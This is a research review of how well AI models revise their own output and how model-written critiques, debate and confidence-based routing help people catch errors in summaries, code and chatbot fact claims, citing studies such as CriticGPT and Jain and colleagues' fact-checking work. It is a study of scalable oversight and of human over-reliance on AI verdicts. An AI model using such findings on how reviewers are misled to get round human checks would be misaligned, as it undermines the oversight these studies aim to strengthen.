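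Low confidence is an imperfect sign of error, so this alone doesn't prove that the edits missed the mistakes, but the quality ratings also suggest that they did. Professional translators assessed more than a million words of output from four of the models. After GPT-5.2 revised its own translations, its score for style and terminology rose by 6.5 points and its score for accuracy fell by 1.2. Accuracy also fell slightly for two of the other three models. In a smaller comparison, translators chose between DeepSeek-V3's first and last versions of passages in German and Spanish. For fluency, they preferred the revision in 76.5% of cases and the original in 2.0%. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50.0% and the original in 15.7%. The rest were ties. Revision therefore did better on accuracy in this comparison than in the ratings.

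The researchers also calculated the probability DeepSeek-V3 assigned to each translation. Revision made the text more probable as target-language writing but, in most settings, less probable as a translation of the source. The model moved the text towards wording it was likely to produce anyway. Telling it to concentrate on accuracy raised its accuracy score by one point, but the general instruction to improve the translation gave a higher total score.

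Readers often like text that a model has corrected alone. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), three professional translators ranked five Korean versions of each of 886 English passages, with 1 as the best rank. GPT-4o-mini's revisions of a machine translation averaged 2.39 when it was given one passage at a time and 2.22 when it was given the whole document. Human post-editors' revisions averaged 2.58. The lowest-ranked version, apparently the unrevised machine translation, averaged 4.49. A small model from 2024 therefore did at least as well as professionals at this kind of rewriting. However, Kim and Kim found that most of the model's edits were paraphrases, and a single ranking does not show whether the translators preferred a version because it was more natural or because it was more accurate.

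### Needless edits and new errors

Paraphrase is harmless in some texts, but a transcript should keep the speaker's exact words. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models correct the output of speech-recognition software. They report that simply asking a model to correct the text introduced more errors than it fixed. Given "where is the nist hotel", one model apologised that it couldn't answer the question. Another changed "it must remember be one or the other" to "It must be remembered to be one or the other", which is more grammatical but further from the recording.

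Their remedy was to have the model first decide whether a sentence contains an error and, if it finds none, leave the sentence unchanged. Otherwise, the model locates the doubtful word, lists words that sound similar and picks one. A last step checks the reasoning and restores the original if anything is missing. On one set of Chinese recordings, the speech-recognition software made 4.62 errors per 100 characters, and 4.01 remained after GPT-4o corrected its output this way. Wrong characters fell from 4.42 to 3.45, but missing ones rose from 0.12 to 0.34 and extra ones from 0.08 to 0.22. Even with these checks, the increase in missing and extra characters offset more than a third of the reduction in wrong ones.

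In a more serious example, a news summary correctly reported that Carlos Watson, the founder of Ozy Media, had been arrested on fraud charges, but called the struggling company "thriving". CoVe corrected the description and added several sentences of background from its search. The new version stated that Watson had been arrested and, a little later, that there was no information about his arrest. RARR, which kept much closer to the original wording, corrected the description in a single sentence. When 25 people rated ten corrected summaries from each system, RARR averaged 6.8 out of 10 and CoVe 5.4.

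The two systems' instructions explain much of this. RARR's worked examples show the model how small a correction can be, while CoVe leaves the model to decide how much to rewrite. Tan and colleagues found that instructions can also cause damage when a model revises a translation without seeing the source text. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy score fell by 3.8 points when it revised its own translations this way, even though the instructions told it to keep the meaning.

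### Damage over many edits

A model may edit a long document dozens of times, and an error from one edit carries over into the next. Laban and colleagues measured an average loss of about 25% after 20 edits, but the damage was very uneven. In most rounds the models returned the document nearly intact. About 80% of the total loss came from occasional failures in which a single pair of edits, an instruction and its reverse, lowered the document's score by at least ten points out of 100. After 20 edits, 38% of documents edited by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% of those edited by GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure.

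A short trial is a poor guide to how well a model preserves a document's content over many edits. GPT-5.4's score for preserving content was 94.3% after two edits and 71.5% after 20. In a longer run, it was still falling after 100 edits, when it was 58.7%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but ended at 48% and 64%, respectively. Scores were also lower for longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and at 59.9% on documents of 10,000 tokens.

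The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Weaker models mostly lost content, while stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot because nothing is visibly missing. All four models that Laban and colleagues tried with tools for reading files and running code did worse than without them, by six points on average. The researchers had expected that the tools might help, since a program can replace one line without touching the others. The models did worse partly because they kept rewriting whole files themselves instead of using code to make the edits.

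After the study attracted attention, its publisher, Microsoft Research, added a clarification in May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Microsoft Research described the test as a stress test with a simplified set of tools, and argued that commercial products can limit such damage by checking the document between steps. That is plausible, but the statement gives no figures for any product.

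Newer systems do considerably better at individual editing tasks. In *WordEval*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI agents 642 tasks in Microsoft Word, ranging from making a word bold to inserting a chart and then labelling it. A program checked that each requested change had taken effect and that certain other parts of the document, such as the surrounding text, were intact. On tasks that combined several edits, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 succeeded 84.4% of the time, compared with an average of 69.4% for three people. On single edits, it succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the people. The other seven agents completed between 29.2% and 61.5% of the combined tasks.

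WordEval measures whether an agent can make a handful of edits in a small, purpose-made document. It doesn't cover 20 edits in a row, and *DocOps* (2026), another test of document editing, found that agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of changes over many steps. The WordEval instructions also specified the exact place and change, so the agents never had to find a fault themselves.

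## Finding errors with the help of model-written critiques

Current models can make most edits they are told to, but someone first has to notice that an edit is needed. A model can help by critiquing a draft, with a person accepting or rejecting each comment. This is useful only if judging a comment is easier than finding the fault unaided.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested model-written critiques on summaries. Labellers asked questions about stories and articles, such as what the setting was, and wrote down what was wrong with a model's answers. One answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game. The researchers trained a model to imitate these critiques and to do related tasks, such as deciding whether a summary had any flaws.

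In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary of a text they had not seen before. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, labellers working alone found a flaw 54% of the time, and those with critiques found one 78% of the time.

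The extra flaws might not have been real, since a written complaint can persuade people even when it is wrong. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had labellers write misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Other labellers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers' critiques. Assistance therefore helped labellers find more real flaws without noticeably increasing the share of false alarms.

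The experiment shows augmentation, but it can't show complementarity because it had no model-only arm. The biggest increase was in minor flaws found. The researchers also chose long texts and told labellers to read only as much as they needed, which left plenty for a model to add. Raters found the model's critiques helpful less often than critiques written by people, so a critic can be useful without being better than the person it assists.

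### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model that can tell that a summary is flawed may still fail to point out the flaw. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries of the same text and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first method, the model scored how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower score. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder valid criticism. If the scores pick better summaries than the critiques do, the scores contain information about quality that the critiques leave out.

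With summaries, the scores picked better than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for larger and smaller models. The critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries matters for correction because a person can check a comment but can do little with a bare score. It doesn't prove that the model had identified a particular flaw and left it out, because a score can also reflect indirect clues, such as a writing style that often goes with mistakes.

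McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained one set of models to say whether code contained a planted bug and another to write critiques of the code. The critics often caught bugs that the yes-or-no models missed. In the 10% of cases where the largest yes-or-no model was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

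### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The critic in that study, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. The 2022 model had only imitated human critiques, so it was unlikely to make a criticism that no labeller would have thought of. McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

To begin the training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code from ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function should return several separate empty lists, but the altered version returns the same list several times, so a change to one appears in all of them. The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

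The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or an invented bug. They also gave each critique an overall rating, following instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. The researchers trained CriticGPT's reward model on these overall ratings.

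Planting bugs makes the ratings more reliable. When the code had no known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. But people and models make different kinds of mistakes, so a critic trained on human-made bugs may miss some of the bugs that models typically produce.

### Coverage and false alarms

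A critique with ten comments is more likely to mention a given bug than one with two, but it is also more likely to include something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. A program makes the critic quote a passage of the code, which forces it to comment on that passage, and collects four possible continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and extends each in four ways, repeating this until it has done four rounds. The first round produces 4 candidates and the other three produce 8 each, or 28 in all. The program then picks the candidate with the highest total:

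> reward-model score + length bonus × number of passages commented on

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.4 with five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the program picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so it picks the long one. By changing the bonus, an organisation can decide how many false alarms to tolerate without retraining the critic. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

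Other ways of finding more bugs also produce false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pooled the findings of repeated, independent readings of the same code. It reports that extra readings brought diminishing returns but reached no clear limit, and gives the false-alarm rate beside every figure for bugs found.

### People, the critic and both together

The participants in the CriticGPT study were contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes to review each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up. In the combined arm, the review form already contained CriticGPT's critique, and contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but added new ones less often.

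McAleese and colleagues tested all the arrangements on planted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, rated the results. On both sets:

- Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone.
- Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.
- They included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working alone.

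McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance, why the unaided contractors missed so much: the contractors wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers think some people could have beaten the critic, but the contractors were the people whose judgements OpenAI was using.

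The results support two readings. The favourable one is that the team achieves a better trade-off between coverage and false alarms than the critic alone. Adjusting the length bonus can reduce CriticGPT's false alarms, but it then misses more bugs. Adding a person reduced false alarms at about the same coverage, which no setting of the critic alone matched. The less favourable reading is that the person added nothing to the main task of finding bugs, and the team fell short of complementarity.

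Which reading matters more depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who describe a later OpenAI code reviewer, calculate the value of a comment in this way:

> value = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour of later work, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 48 − 5 − 1 = 42 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance saves 6 − 5 − 4.5 = −3.5 minutes, a net loss, so the critic should leave it out. But if catching the bug would save a hundred hours, even the doubtful comment is well worth reading, and a person who only removes false alarms contributes little.

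The overall ratings favour the sceptical reading. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors 62.8% of the time, and preferred the team's critiques to the contractors' 60.4% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, and the study doesn't report how often raters preferred the critic to the team. Still, raters had instructions to value accuracy and mark down nitpicks, and the team did not get a higher preference rate even though it raised fewer false alarms. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the study, says that raters preferred the team to an unaided person more than 60% of the time, but doesn't mention that the critic did about as well without a person.

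### Second looks at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the answers were not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these reviews the critique led the contractor to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, where a second contractor reviewed answers without critiques, only 6% of "flawless" answers received similarly poor ratings.

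The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had raised a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't mean that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. If the critic had raised a problem in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the whole set. Reviewers with critiques would then have downgraded the same share of answers as second raters who read everything, while reading only a quarter as many. The study doesn't report how often the critic raised a problem, so the result is better evidence that a critic can select answers for people to reread than that it helps people judge what they read.

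Some of the downgrades may also have been mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading a critique that describes a problem that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues ran one test with a known right answer, which avoids this difficulty, and critiques didn't help significantly. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from two attempts at a hard competition problem, without running either. The researchers suspect that one critique wasn't enough, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution. They also assumed, without testing it, that finding more errors in training answers leads to better models.

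### When the critique comes first

Giving people a critique can also discourage them from looking elsewhere for errors. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers started some reviews from scratch and others with a list of comments by GPT-4.

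GPT-4's lists contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found a median of 50% with or without a list. If developers and GPT-4 had missed problems independently, their combined separate reviews would have contained about 70%. But developers who started from a list kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked without a list. They also took longer on average (56 minutes against 42), though the difference was not statistically significant.

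In a third arrangement, the list contained every planted problem. Developers then usually reported them all, but still saved no time because they had to check each comment against the code. With either kind of list, the final review was about as good as the list itself. This may explain why critiques helped in the CriticGPT study but not in this one. CriticGPT found many more bugs than the contractors did, while GPT-4's lists were slightly worse than the developers' own reviews.

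Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own, but developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared AI reviews shown at the start with a version that developers could consult when they wanted, in a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference isn't evidence that they found more bugs that way.

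### Stronger critics

CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, while OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole project and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities, so better information can improve both. When they put the reviewer into use, they accepted catching slightly fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. When a critic checks code during a model's training, they accept more false alarms in order to catch more bugs, because a false alarm there doesn't interrupt anyone.

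Critics have improved quickly. The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test ran on Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and caught 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. The newer model caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the change was merged and 64.2% of those discovered only later, so a critic can evidently find many bugs that people overlook. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on private company code, where a reviewer more often needs to know things that the change doesn't show.

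More computation helps, but some ways of using it are much more cost-effective than others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to explore the project more improved results by up to 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost, while using several agents together improved them by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost.

Bugs that have already survived a set of tests are harder to find. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models 90 patches (small code changes) written by AI agents. All of the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run code, and the researchers varied an "effort" setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models approved this share of the wrong patches:

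| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The models rarely rejected correct patches, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all settings. A rejection was therefore fairly good evidence of a bug, but an approval was weak evidence that the code was sound. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some approvals of those patches may have been reasonable. Shen and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so their results don't show whether a developer would have caught the wrong patches that the models approved.

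### What happens to critiques in real projects

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects or possible improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked what the code was meant to do, discussed testing and explained things to each other. Adopted AI suggestions tended to increase the code's length and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did.

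An adoption rate doesn't measure accuracy, because developers may ignore good suggestions from a machine, and between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment. People also wrote nearly all of the code under review, so the figures are weak evidence of how well AI reviewers correct generated code.

OpenAI reports a much better response to its own reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This figure counts any change made in response to a comment, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted adopted suggestions. OpenAI had also designed the reviewer to comment only when a problem was likely to be real and important. For code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 46% of comments led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. The reviewer also caught a smaller share of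 known bugs in Codex's code. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so both may miss some of the same errors, but the bugs in the two sets of code may also differ in how hard they are to find.

Even useful critiques leave people with a lot to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI reviews and finding it easier to keep up with the number of code changes. A survey can't show what would have happened without the tool, and people with the most code to review may be the most likely to use it. Respondents found it more useful for the company to set aside time and resources for reviewing, and for authors to do more of the checking before submitting their code.

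### Reviewers who lack expertise

A developer can often test a criticism by running the code. Someone who doesn't know the subject has fewer ways to tell a good critique from a bad one, and may defer to the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such deference partly explains Bowman and colleagues' 2022 result, in which people questioning a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6), perhaps because they answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

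That strategy can produce complementarity, but it doesn't protect against errors on questions where the person knows nothing. The evidence for it is indirect, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The strategy also doesn't explain the gains on the story questions, where Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern and participants could look up quotations in the text.

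Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people consulted GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model argue for each of the two possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read answers by GPT-4 and checked them online. Half also received questions from the model to guide their research, but these did not improve results overall. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

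Another approach is to have people criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The model, a small version of Qwen2.5, answered 46.1% correctly, and people working alone did worse. People were 53.1% accurate when they assessed the model's answers and 56.3% accurate when they assessed critiques of those answers. These gains are modest, and the model was weak, so its mistakes may have been easier to spot than a current model's.

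People may also do better when they hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for one statement, which was false in half of the sessions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A critique that presents only the case against a draft may therefore be less useful than one accompanied by a defence.

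The people in these experiments were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and they still did not do much better than that. Carro and colleagues also used models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Both models were far more accurate without a debate than the people were after one.

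## Checking facts in generated sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used routing to help people and an AI system do better together than either did alone at the checking step of correction. They asked both whether single sentences written by a chatbot were true. Nobody rewrote the false sentences, so the results don't show whether routing also helps with repairing text.

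### The sentences and the AI rater

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. They dropped any sentence that a fact-checker thought contained nothing to check, which left 1,918. In a typical example, an answer about green lakes includes the words "these elements act as fertilizers for algae". A checker has to read the previous sentence to learn that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

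The AI rater was a version of the Gemini 1.5 Pro model that Jain and colleagues had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies out relevant quotations, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence. A program discarded incorrectly formatted runs, leaving about 33 on average. The majority verdict among these became the AI's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. If 30 of 33 verdicts are "accurate", the confidence is 0.91, while an even split gives 0.5, the lowest possible value. The confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the answer was right.

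In the first wave of the study, 475 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, checked the sentences without AI help. They were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received about 5.5 usable ratings, and the majority verdict was right on 80.6% of the sentences, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7%. The AI was more accurate than the majority by either figure, at 87.7%.

### Routing the doubtful sentences to people

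Jain and colleagues kept the AI's answer wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority verdict on the other 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the people on 71.3%. Combining them this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain over the AI alone. In a later wave, people saw the AI rater's search results and quotations while judging the low-confidence sentences, and accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

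The routing formula reproduces both results. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the set, so each gain is 0.146 times the difference between the people's accuracy and the AI's:

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Gain over the AI | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | – | 87.7% |
| People without help (majority) | 71.3% | 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points | 89.3% |
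| People with evidence (majority) | 84.5% | 0.146 × 24.0 = 3.5 points | 91.2% |

The last figure differs from the reported 91.3% only by rounding. Perfect judgement on the 280 sentences would have brought the total to about 93.5%. The AI made the remaining errors with confidence, and no person sees them under this arrangement.

Much of the accuracy of assisted checking comes from the majority vote. One person with the evidence was right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, while the majority was right on 84.5%. By the same formula, an organisation that gave each doubtful sentence to a single assisted checker would have reached about 89.8% overall. Voting also takes a lot of time. Assisted people completed about 15 ratings an hour, so five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take roughly 100 hours. The organisation would get about 67 more sentences right than with the AI alone,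 which is around an hour and a half of work for each additional correct sentence.

### Evidence, verdicts and opposed arguments

Before settling on evidence, Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help in a second wave. About 72 people took part in each arm, and nobody took part in more than one. Each assisted group saw a different selection from the AI rater's output, with a warning that it might mislead them, and a tenth group had no help. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 doubtful sentences:

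| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did very well if the AI was right and very badly if it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about four in ten doubtful sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People still over-relied on the AI when its confidence score was added, and also when they saw only the verdict and the score. Showing the verdict alone did no statistically significant harm.

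Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, probably because readers still had to decide whether a quotation supported the sentence. The quotations were also copied word for word, so they could be sound even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without the selected quotations made little difference (68.7%), but the study was too small to show that selecting quotations was what helped.

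In another arm, people saw two versions of the AI's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They scored 64.9%, which was not significantly different from having no help, and the arguments made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues, who had not trained the model to argue both sides, suggest that people may have ignored the material because it was twice as long as any other form of help. Carro and colleagues ran more successful debates with a much stronger model, giving each side three turns limited to about 100 words each. Their participants were also new to the subject, and about half started with a false belief about it, so they had more to learn from an opposing argument than people who could check a sentence online.

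The case against verdicts is stronger than the case for evidence. The gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest for the best of nine comparisons. When the researchers offered other participants a bonus for accuracy, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a smaller difference that was not significant. Even with the bonus, the harm from seeing reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong appeared strongly again. Every form of help made people slower.

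### An earlier warning about explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already found that explanations could mislead people in this way. The experiment gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, taken from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a verdict from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with an explanation based on those passages, or both.

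People were right on 59% of the claims without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation looked like the better tool, because people took one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the passages. But it did them serious harm when it was wrong:

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
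| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

(The columns refer to ChatGPT's single explanation of each claim, whether or not the group saw it.)

People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that they did not notice a difference. When they did catch an error, it was often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a burial false and then gave facts that confirmed it. Adding the passages to the explanation eliminated the time savings and did not significantly improve accuracy over the passages alone.

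Showing people arguments for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance, but it also lowered their accuracy by 14 points on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. A model can argue fluently for a falsehood. When ChatGPT was asked to support the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by number of wins, it asserted that he did. In its opposing explanation, it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader with only the two explanations could not tell which rank was correct.

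ChatGPT's own verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, more than people managed with either the passages or the explanation, so none of this was complementarity. Each group had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Jain and colleagues' design differs mainly in that it asked for people's help only where the AI was unsure. On those sentences, people were already more accurate than the AI.

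### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues ran a third wave with people from the same pool, many of whom had done more fact-checking since, both in this study and for other teams. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful ones they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Each person had seen only a small part of the set, so remembering particular sentences probably explains little of the improvement, but some of it may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

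The forms of help that the researchers tried again no longer improved the result. With the doubtful sentences going to a majority vote as before, accuracy on the whole set was:

| Help given to practised people | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Full output without the confidence score | 89.3% |
| Full output with the confidence score | 88.9% |

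The difference between evidence and no help was not significant. Seeing the full output with the confidence score significantly lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. That was still better than the AI's 60.5%, so routing these sentences to people improved accuracy even with the most misleading form of help. The researchers also tried other confidence thresholds for each kind of help, but help never raised accuracy appreciably.

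A practised checker presumably finds good sources without the AI, so quotations save them little effort, while a wrong verdict stated confidently can still mislead them. The result also means an organisation can't test a checking tool once on new recruits and assume it will keep helping them as they gain experience.

### How much of the gain comes from assistance

Jain and colleagues report that evidence raised routed accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, and the assisted ones came from a later wave open to all earlier participants. The researchers acknowledge that practice may therefore account for part of the difference.

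Accuracy with evidence was 91.3%, only one point above the 90.3% that practised raters reached unassisted. Even that difference may overstate the benefit of evidence, because the votes behind the 91.3% probably used more than five ratings per sentence, compared with about 3.6 for the 90.3%, and votes generally become more accurate with more voters. The third wave gives a fairer comparison because its arms ran at the same time with the same number of ratings. In that wave, evidence added 0.2 points.

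For less practised people, the fairest comparison is the second wave, in which all the arms also ran at the same time. Evidence raised individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences by six points, or about 0.9 points over the whole set. Evidence probably adds about one point to routed accuracy when the checkers are new to the task and close to nothing when they are experienced.

The gain from routing is better supported. Routing sentences to practised people without AI help raised accuracy from 87.7% to 90.3%, so complementarity did not depend on the assistance. However, Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it did well on the same 1,918 sentences on which they report their results. A stricter test would choose the threshold on one set of sentences and measure the gain on another.

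Luck in choosing the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The AI's 60.5% accuracy is not suspiciously low either, because a well-calibrated rater should be right on no more than about 62% of sentences where its confidence is 0.62 or less. People's new ratings in the third wave were again more accurate than the AI's on these sentences, but the sentences and the AI's answers were the same in every wave, so this retested only the human ratings. Shi and colleagues, including Jain as a senior author, found that routing added almost nothing on average on other tasks when thresholds were set on separate items.

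The labels may also favour people a little. The sentences the AI was unsure about probably include some that are open to dispute. The crowdworkers may have agreed with the trained fact-checkers on these because people tend to read an ambiguous sentence the same way. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report checking the doubtful ones separately.

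### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence can help only if people look at it, and they often don't follow links to sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier studies in which people clicked between 10% and 28% of such links. In their own experiment, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents that opened on the same screen. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They said the evidence informed 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

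Some participants also saw a written explanation, which made them less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one). Unlike in Si and colleagues' experiment, the explanations did not make people significantly more likely to follow wrong advice. A plausible reason is that people could compare the explanation with the documents, and some reported spotting errors in the AI's logic that way.

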